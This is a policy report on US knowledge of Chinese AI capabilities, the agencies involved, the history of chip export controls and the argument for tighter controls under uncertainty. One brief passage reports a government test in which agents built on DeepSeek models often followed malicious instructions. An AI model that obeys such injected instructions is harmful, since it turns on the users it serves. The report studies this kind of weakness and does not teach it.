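# What the US Government Knows About Chinese AI, and How Uncertainty Shapes Strategy and Export Controls

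## Chinese AI developers, the US agencies that follow them, and the chip rules

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and since October 2022 successive administrations have tightened the restrictions, loosened them and tightened them again. These restrictions are export controls, US rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The chips supply compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run AI models. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how good Chinese AI is and how fast it is improving, and US officials have to estimate both.

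Officials have to approve or refuse licence applications now, even though estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI differ widely. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The same month, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, described a Chinese model from July as practically equal to the most advanced model from Anthropic, a leading US developer. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap might grow to nine months.

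Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI differ partly because they use different measures. Some give the percentage difference in test scores, while others give the capability lag, which is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. A gap of a few points can mean a long lag when scores rise slowly and a short one when they rise fast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China". It's also unclear which policy a given estimate supports, since a small gap might be a reason to guard the lead more closely or a sign that the controls have already failed.

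### The Chinese developers

Eight companies matter most here. Four are large internet firms: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), TikTok's owner ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Hunyuan), and Baidu (ERNIE). The other four are younger and smaller: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, and Zhipu (GLM), which also uses the name Z.ai. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also lists public laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of AI, but attributes most of the industry's growth to private technology firms, supported by the state. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), names seven leading developers, the same companies without ByteDance.

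DeepSeek changed the American debate in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled the best US ones. Nvidia, the main US maker of AI chips, then lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek was small then and still is. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts its headcount at the end of 2025 at one twentieth of Anthropic's. Even China's biggest tech companies spend less than their American counterparts. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

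Chinese developers also tend to release open-weight models, unlike most American developers. A model's weights, or parameters, are the many numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download, run, test and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Chan explains the Chinese preference for openness as a strategy for adoption, since free models attract developers who want good performance and watch their costs.

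By late 2026, Chinese developers' practice on releasing model weights had become mixed. Moonshot still released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model. That same month, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, its 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) describes this as a change from earlier Qwen flagships. In December, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

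DeepSeek and Zhipu are known for releasing models with open weights, including Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 in February 2026. The evidence for MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu is weaker. In June, CNAS described all seven companies on its list as open-weight publishers, but it did not distinguish each firm's strongest model from its lesser ones. CNAS also wrote that ByteDance's release around the Lunar New Year had open weights, which is doubtful because ByteDance has usually sold its strongest Doubao models only as a service and published the weights of smaller ones.

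### What goes into a frontier model, and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer refines the model with specialised examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026.

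Both stages use up chips, data, algorithms and the time of skilled staff. An outsider can see some of these much better than others.

Chips are physical goods, and legal sales leave a trail of licences, customs records and company accounts. Nvidia, for example, told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in one quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two practices make it harder to trace where chips go and who uses them. One is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not permit. The other is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents the computing power of chips in a data centre, often in a third country, without ever receiving the chips. An export record may then show a legal shipment to Malaysia but not who uses the chips.

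Data is harder to observe. This may not matter much for pre-training, since Qian argues that Chinese and American laboratories draw on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Post-training data is specialised, and developers have little reason to disclose it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial exception. When a Chinese developer distils an American model, its questions pass through the American company's servers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anthropic's counts of 16 million such exchanges in a disclosure of February 2026 and 151 million in a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September. These attributions come from one company, and Beijing rejects the accusations and describes distillation as a common practice in the industry.

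Outsiders can learn a surprising amount about Chinese laboratories' algorithms, because the laboratories publish technical reports and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its structure. Chan's testimony describes several methods that outsiders have studied this way. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each fragment of text activates only part of the model, so a very large model needs less computation to run. Outsiders cannot see the failed experiments, the exact training recipe or whatever the laboratory chose to leave out of its report.

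Conference papers and employment histories also contain information about staff. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Such counts don't show what the researchers are working on.

A finished model is the easiest thing to examine once its developer releases it. Before then, outsiders may not know it exists. ChinaTalk makes this point about American companies, which often keep their strongest models internal for months, and cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush to release theirs. Chinese laboratories could start holding models back without outsiders noticing.

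### Who does what in Washington

No single office both puts these fragments together and decides the chip rules. The intelligence community, the group of US agencies coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, collects secret information and writes classified assessments. Little of that work is public. In an official publication on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* calls it the most comprehensive government report on the matter to date. It covers how Chinese firms obtain capabilities, a narrower subject than how capable they are.

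The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls and decides on licence applications. Its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, answers to Congress for the results. In July 2026 he testified that there had been "minimal exports" to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip whose export the administration had decided to allow, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

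The Commerce Department also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the capabilities and safety of AI models, including Chinese ones. In a September 2025 CAISI test, CNAS reports, software agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. By June 2026 the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, and CNAS complains that each came out weeks or months after the model it covered.

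The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy between departments, can settle disputes among them or overrule one of them. The Treasury usually relies on sanctions and the screening of foreign investment, but in November 2026 it moved directly into chip policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a new rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally say that others wrote their rules. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all, which is a natural inference, but one made from outside the government.

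The Defense Department keeps a list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, but its judgements do not bind BIS. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that BIS approved chip sales to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military.

Congress writes the statutes that BIS acts under, and its committees obtain information from the executive branch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees BIS, and the public knows about those approvals because the committee released licensing records in November 2026. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party holds hearings and investigates, but cannot itself send bills to the floor. The intelligence committees of both chambers receive classified briefings that other members mostly do not.

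### The chip controls since 2022

BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Both work out to a TPP of 8,000, so a manufacturer gains nothing on this measure by quoting speeds for shorter numbers.

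The first controls were in the October 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises along with its 2023 revisions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* recounts how those revisions extended the controls to chips sent to third countries for companies headquartered in China. Later decisions concerned two Nvidia chips: the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit within the 2023 limits, and the more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* gives the sequence of decisions on the H200, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the regulations of 2025 and of November 2026.

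| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS reinforces the controls on buying and making advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers | Morrison Foerster |
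| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China | Nvidia's disclosure |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales | Nvidia's disclosure |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | Financial Express |
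| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 applications | Financial Express |
| November 2026 | BIS issues the remote-access rule and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Uncertainty about capability, resources and intentions

People who argue over "how advanced Chinese AI is" are often arguing about different things.

Uncertainty about capability concerns how well the best Chinese models write software, find security flaws or carry out research, and whether developers have better models they have not released. Tests reduce this uncertainty for any model that testers can obtain.

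Uncertainty about resources is about what Chinese developers have to work with, mainly chips, but also money, electricity, data and people. It persists even when the trade is legal. According to the House committee's records, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, but two months later Kessler testified that H200 exports were minimal. Both can be true, because chips can be approved without being delivered.

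Uncertainty about intentions concerns what the developers and the Chinese government mean to do. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and public services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, however. CNAS holds that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. The two readings are partly compatible but raise different worries. A possible covert project, meaning a large AI development effort whose existence or scale a state deliberately conceals, involves uncertainty about both intentions and resources, since the state would have to want the project and have the chips for it.

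Qian argues that much American anxiety comes from confusing these questions, as when people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities. Her clearest example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but electricity can't be used to train frontier models without advanced chips. She is arguing against using China as a reason not to regulate AI in the United States, but people can also mistake a lack of declared ambition for a lack of capability. A government that announces no race to AGI may still be able to run one.

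Chip controls directly affect only the resources available to Chinese developers. How much the controls hold back capability depends on how far those developers can make up for the shortage through distillation and more efficient methods. Whether that effect is worth the cost to American companies depends a good deal on what one thinks China intends.

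## Why the US government knows little about Chinese AI work

US officials rarely give figures for Chinese AI capability that outsiders can check, and the public cannot see classified assessments. Outsiders have to infer what the government knows from official statements, a few leaks, and what anyone could learn from the available sources. On that evidence, the government can learn a good deal about Chinese models once developers release them, but it probably knows much less about the chips developers use and the models they have not released.

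### What the sources show and where they fail

Analysts learn most from what Chinese developers publish, but the developers choose what to disclose and when. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek described the design in detail and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. It said this figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, which an analyst would need in order to estimate the company's real resources. DeepSeek did not acknowledge owning Nvidia A100 chips and using them in preparatory work for its R1 model until September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, in material accompanying an article in the journal Nature. Released weights are harder to misrepresent than the claims in a paper, but they reveal little about the hardware that trained the model.

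Chinese-language procurement notices, job advertisements, local government announcements and press interviews fill in some of what the papers omit. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records and found 24 contracts for AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 chips named in those contracts. But 24 contracts is a small sample, and the military can keep its more sensitive purchases off public websites.

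Company filings are useful only for learning about developers that have to publish them. Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their revenue, losses and research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A company may report in its filings what it spent on rented computing without naming the chips or the data centre. DeepSeek had no public accounts when it released R1 because it was a private company funded by a hedge fund.

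Trade data can also mislead, because the country on the invoice may not be where the chips end up. Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. It explained that customers centralise their invoicing there.

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which models run inside. Analysts combine the images with documents. The Washington Times (2025) describes a survey by Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, which listed 207 Chinese AI data centres with their addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main backers. One, built jointly by several companies under US sanctions, sits about 30 yards under water off Hainan. A private survey like this can reveal a surprising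 amount about location and ownership, but its capacity figures are harder to trust because they depend partly on what operators and local governments claim.

None of these sources shows what a laboratory's managers intend or what they have decided to hold back. Governments traditionally learn such things from human sources and intercepted communications, which the public knows about mainly through leaks. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Rebuilding such a network takes years. In May 2025, the CIA released Mandarin-language videos inviting Chinese officials to make contact, which suggests it still wanted more sources. In its summary of a Senate intelligence bill a year later, Senator Warner's office (2026) promised more money to recruit intelligence officers and expand foreign collection.

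The best-known case of interception concerns Huawei. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by newspapers in 2014 showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's headquarters network. According to one of them, the agency had so much data that staff did not know what to do with it. The documents are evidence that the agency could once break into a Chinese technology company's network, but they predate DeepSeek and the other young developers and don't show what the agency reads now.

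American companies see some Chinese AI work that US agencies may not. AI developers can observe suspected distillation in their own traffic, and chip makers talk to their customers' engineers. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote that records from Nvidia showed its staff helping DeepSeek in 2024 to train models more efficiently on Nvidia chips. He added that there was no public sign at the time that China's military was using DeepSeek's technology. If his account is right, Nvidia engineers had inside knowledge of DeepSeek's methods months before the debate in Washington over whether its efficiency claims were real.

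### Why the gaps persist

Some of the uncertainty comes from models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, from June 2026, calls China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. It quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who thinks it "quite possible" that Chinese developers privately hold very good models but gives no evidence. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replies in the article that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive model. Neither man can settle the question from outside. American laboratories sometimes brief US officials before a release, as OpenAI did in 2024, but Chinese laboratories have no obvious reason to do the same.

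Beijing has also made the open sources harder to use. In spring 2023, the academic database CNKI cut off much of its content to foreign universities, and the financial data company Wind restricted what it sold abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including the Georgetown centre's, had helped prompt the restrictions. Publishing a finding from open sources shows the other side which source to close, a problem that secret collection shares in a milder form.

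Chinese researchers have also become harder to reach. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. American researchers used to get an informal sense of their Chinese colleagues' work from conferences and visits. Travel limits give them fewer chances to do so, even where Chinese researchers still publish papers.

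The US government still has too few people who can interpret the information it does get. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2020 that the intelligence agencies had not adapted enough to China's growing influence on technology. In July 2025, Cara Labrador of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that in a crisis the government could not wait months to hire and clear AI experts, and proposed a reserve corps of experts who already had clearances. Her colleague Jenny Marron pointed out that the administration was cutting budgets and staff across the government while giving agencies new AI work. CAISI's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks before the piece appeared, and no statute established it.

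Even a well-staffed agency would depend on private firms for some of this information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the committee has "repeatedly heard that a gap exists in engaging leading U.S ..." about foreign attempts to exploit or steal from them. The committee wants the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to exchange information with the firms, including on efforts to copy a model's capabilities. The firms would take part voluntarily, and they have reasons to hesitate, since a report to the government may expose a security failure or lose them a customer.

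Relying on company disclosures can also make it harder to establish who was behind an attack. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, described an extortion operation from the previous August in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the operation as run from China. The details closely resemble a case with at least 17 victims that Anthropic published in August 2025 and had not attributed to China. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had further evidence or someone simplified a company's report along the way.

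Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to conceal their hardware, since silence about their chips protects their suppliers and their access to more. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had a large stock of restricted Nvidia chips that it could not talk about because of the controls. He gave no proof. A year later, an unnamed senior administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, and would probably remove technical signs of their use before release. The official declined to explain how the government knew, and DeepSeek could hardly confirm the claim without admitting a breach.

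The controls may also make Chinese methods harder to predict. Mike Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission that monitors China's economy and security, told the Washington Times that engineers cut off from hardware will look for "alternative pathways and novel solutions". An American analyst who expects Chinese laboratories to follow the American route, only later and with fewer chips, may watch for the wrong things. But the controls also give the government some of its information about chips, through licence applications and enforcement cases. Nobody outside the government can work out whether the controls leave it knowing more or less overall.

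### The Huawei phone and DeepSeek R1

On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip was made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, examined one for Bloomberg and found that SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process. Nanometre figures are industry labels for generations of manufacturing, and a lower figure means more transistors in the same area. SMIC's process was well past the threshold the US had set ten months earlier, in October 2022, when it restricted equipment for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

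Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China when the phone appeared. A week later, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the government needed more information about the chip's "character and composition" before commenting. On 19 September, Raimondo told a House committee that the United States had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale.

Raimondo made her statement three weeks after the launch, and it concerned volume, so it was not the failed forecast that people sometimes call it. Before the launch, the clearest public sign of what officials expected was the rule, which was based on the assumption that controls could hold Chinese chipmaking near the older generation. A warning had come in July 2022, when TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. A mining chip repeats one simple circuit many times, so it was reasonable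 to doubt that SMIC could make a phone processor, but the company clearly had a 7-nanometre process.

Raimondo was right to ask about scale, but that question was also the hardest to answer from outside. Taking a chip apart shows how the factory made it, but not how many defective chips the factory threw away to get it. Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with the chip, which made it hard to deny that SMIC could produce it in large numbers, but SMIC's costs and its share of working chips remained secret.

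The second surprise concerned a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. Before the release, Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, was on a team that briefed senior government officials, including some on the National Security Council and at the Department of Energy. She told a conference in June 2025 that OpenAI had put its lead over other developers at four to six months, The Washington Times reported. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, about five months after Mulligan's team briefed the officials, and it matched OpenAI's model on many math and coding tests.

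OpenAI's estimate of its lead was about right, but it was wrong about who would catch up first. Mulligan said the first laboratory to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough "was not a U.S. lab; it was a Chinese lab", and she called this jarring for OpenAI, its competitors and the US government. An official who heard the estimate of "four to six months" could still have had no reason to think about China. The estimate also came from a company describing its own lead, and officials had little public material with which to check it.

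There were early signs of DeepSeek's progress too. The company released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, two months before R1. That month, ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The V3 report followed in December. Oliver Guest of IAPS writes that many policymakers seemed "completely caught off guard", although some open sources had pointed out the company's importance months before it received wide attention in the United States.

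### What the agencies say, and what they have orders to collect

The intelligence community's main public statement is its annual threat assessment. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presented the latest edition on 18 March as the view of the whole community. According to Defense One, the new assessment gives AI far more space than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. It calls AI a defining technology of the century and China the most capable competitor. It says "China is driving AI adoption at scale" using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

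Those passages cover resources and adoption. None of them names a Chinese developer or estimates how far China lags in capability or how many chips it has. The previous year's edition was mostly about intentions. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* quotes it as judging that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China had published such a goal in 2017, and a licensing officer can't learn from the judgement how close China has come to meeting it. The agencies may well have classified estimates of the lag, but an unclassified assessment covering every threat to the country has little room for them, and a precise figure could expose a source.

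Between those two editions, in July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. It assigns this work jointly to the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The recommendation is a single sentence in a list about AI adoption, with no deadline and, unlike most items around it, no lead agency. The item just before it puts the Defense Department in charge of continuing to compare how far American, rival and enemy security agencies have adopted AI tools. Under a separate item, CAISI is to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and publish the results "as appropriate".

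The public record of what followed is mostly legislation. In most years, Congress passes an intelligence authorization act, which approves the agencies' budgets and gives them instructions. The latest to become law is part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). One section gave the Director of National Intelligence until mid-February 2026 to write a strategy, and another month to send Congress a copy. The strategy had to cover coordinating the collection and analysis of foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and sharing that intelligence with departments outside the intelligence community, including those responsible for export controls. The law did not require the strategy to be published, so outsiders can't say whether it changed anything.

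The same act treats biotechnology much more thoroughly. Congress ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most authoritative kind of written judgement, on Chinese advances in biotechnology. It also told the Director to count the people in each agency who work on biological threats. The act's public text contains no matching order for Chinese AI. Its AI provisions cover protecting American models from theft, using AI inside the agencies, testing the models they use, and removing DeepSeek's application from their systems. An estimate on Chinese AI may still exist, because the Director can commission one without being asked and the act has a classified annex.

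Lawmakers went somewhat further in the bills for fiscal year 2027. The Senate bill, as the Senate Intelligence Committee reported it in August 2026, has the most direct link to chip policy. It would require the Director to send the President and the intelligence committees an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence to export AI technology. Each licensing decision would then require an intelligence judgement, and exporters would have to wait at least three months. The bill would also set up a three-year pilot at the National Security Agency for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers. None of the bill's eleven AI sections calls for an assessment of how good Chinese models are.

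When the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its intelligence bill in July, the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said his bill had a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race." Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes AI provisions that mainly concern the intelligence agencies' own use of the technology: a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and more money for access to frontier models. Better tools might help analysts get through more Chinese material, but buying them is not the same as collecting intelligence on Chinese laboratories.

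Official assessments of Chinese models have been few and slow. CNAS had counted three from the Commerce Department by June 2026. One of them, published on 30 September 2025, covered DeepSeek models including the original R1, which was by then eight months old. According to CNAS, the department published late even though the technical analyses were already complete. Some of the delay therefore arose after the testing, in review or in deciding what to release. The FBI and two other agencies published a report on distillation in September 2026, but it is not counted here because it did not test a model.

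CNAS wants the department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. This would help catch a large jump in ability early. But three days is very little time to test for dangerous capabilities, and a hurried finding that a model is weak could mislead people more than publishing nothing. Publishing a short notice first and a fuller report later would avoid most of this risk. For tests that should stay secret, CNAS proposes a classified programme at the Department of Energy, which has experience with weapons research.

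### Whether the information is missing or policymakers ignore it

One reasonable explanation is that the government pays too little attention to the information available to it. Chinese developers publish more about their models than American ones do, and public warnings preceded both surprises. The Commerce Department had finished analyses that policymakers were still waiting for. Even the leaked Huawei documents describe an agency with more material than it could read. If this explanation is right, more spying would add material that nobody has time to read, and Washington would do better to hire people who read Chinese and understand machine learning.

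The DeepSeek case fits this view well. Anyone following the company in November 2024 could have tried its reasoning preview and seen that the gap was closing. The Huawei case fits only partly. Public evidence showed that SMIC had a 7-nanometre process, but almost none of it bore on how many good chips SMIC could make, which was what mattered for policy. So the argument holds for models that developers release, but is weaker for manufacturing, the hardware behind a model and anything a laboratory keeps to itself. It will also weaken if more developers follow Alibaba in withholding their best weights.

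Classified records could overturn either conclusion. Intelligence successes usually stay secret while failures tend to become public, so the known cases make the agencies look worse than they are. Raimondo may have had no evidence of production at scale, or she may have had some that she could not reveal. Mulligan described what OpenAI told officials and how they seemed to react, but she couldn't know everything the agencies had told those officials. Neither case establishes that the government did not know. Outsiders can say only that officials showed no public sign of having expected what happened. Outsiders also cannot test officials' hints of secret knowledge, such as the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, and should not give them much weight on their own.

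Indirect evidence suggests that the gaps are real. In 2025, members of the intelligence committees, who read classified reports, still wanted a new strategy for gathering technology intelligence and getting it to the export-control agencies. They would have had less reason to want one if the existing arrangements were working well. This evidence is only moderately strong, because lawmakers also order strategies out of habit. It also points to poor sharing between agencies at least as much as to poor collection.

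Proposals for better open-source collection aim to address both problems, since open material is easier to share. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a report on China's AI industry twice a year, and that the State Department hold monthly meetings where a core group of allies can share what they know. The House bill would require the Director to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people it assigns to the work, according to Federal News Network. It would also require an evaluation of how AI could help manage collection. Congress apparently does not get the spending and staff numbers regularly now, since it has to ask for them. The House included major open-source reforms in the previous year's bill too, but negotiators left them out of the final law.

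## The case for tighter controls under uncertainty

Some people argue that the United States should sell China fewer chips because nobody can say how close Chinese developers are to American ones. They think Washington should assume the gap is small and protect the advantage it can control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this case at the greatest length. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and some analysts who don't sell chips or models largely agree.

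*Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025) is the transcript of a June hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Two months earlier, in a report on DeepSeek, the committee had called for wider export controls and for the government to prepare for a strategic surprise in advanced AI. In August 2025, its chairman, Moolenaar, proposed a moving limit under which China could buy chips at most slightly better than those it could already mass-produce. To set that limit, BIS would need a good estimate of what Chinese factories can mass-produce, which outsiders struggled to establish after Huawei's phone appeared.

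At the June hearing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) testified that AI built in authoritarian countries would carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its developers personally wanted.

### The argument step by step

Supporters present the argument in different orders, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute decides who leads in AI, more than talent, data or clever methods do.
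2. The US lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models.
3. Nobody can be sure how close Chinese developers are, or how soon they could catch up.
4. Falling behind China would be much worse than losing chip sales to it.
5. The United States should therefore restrict chips and the tools for making them now, without waiting for better estimates.

The claim about compute comes from scaling laws, the regular improvement in test results as developers use more compute in training. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, illustrates this with made-up figures. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A discovery that doubles efficiency would let a developer reach 40 percent for $5 million. But Amodei argues that companies spend the savings on a stronger model, so better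 methods don't reduce the demand for chips.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, adds that finding better methods takes compute too, because researchers have to run many experiments. China also has talent, data and cheap energy, but Washington has little control over those. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

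If compute matters this much, Chinese models should be further behind than they are. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power but a lead of only about six months in models. In his 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would need two years to match what the rival can do today. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. These estimates are rough, because several American companies share the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers, but the two-year figure is still more than a year longer than the reported lead.

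Anthropic says Chinese AI is only six months behind because of smuggled chips, rented chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. A sceptic would say that compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. The six-month lag fits both explanations.

### Acting without a good estimate

American officials don't agree on the size of the lead either. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at three to six months, lower than Sacks's estimate. Neither man is known to have published the analysis behind his figure.

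The case for controls doesn't require an exact estimate of the chance that selling China more chips will let it overtake the United States. Refusing the sales is right when that chance, multiplied by the harm of being overtaken, is greater than what the United States loses by refusing. Someone who thinks the harm would be enormous will refuse even when the chance is small, and a new report that halves their estimate of that chance probably won't change their mind.

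Amodei does think L is enormous. His 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he backs two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Anthropic's 2028 paper gives a more immediate example. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

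Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei skips most of the steps between a better model and military domination. A country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to field AI-driven drones. America could have the best model while China has AI working in more factories and vehicles. Anthropic partly concedes this in its paper, which says that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, but still ranks model intelligence as the most important front. The harm from a Chinese lead therefore depends on which capability China leads in and for how long, which a single value for L can't show.

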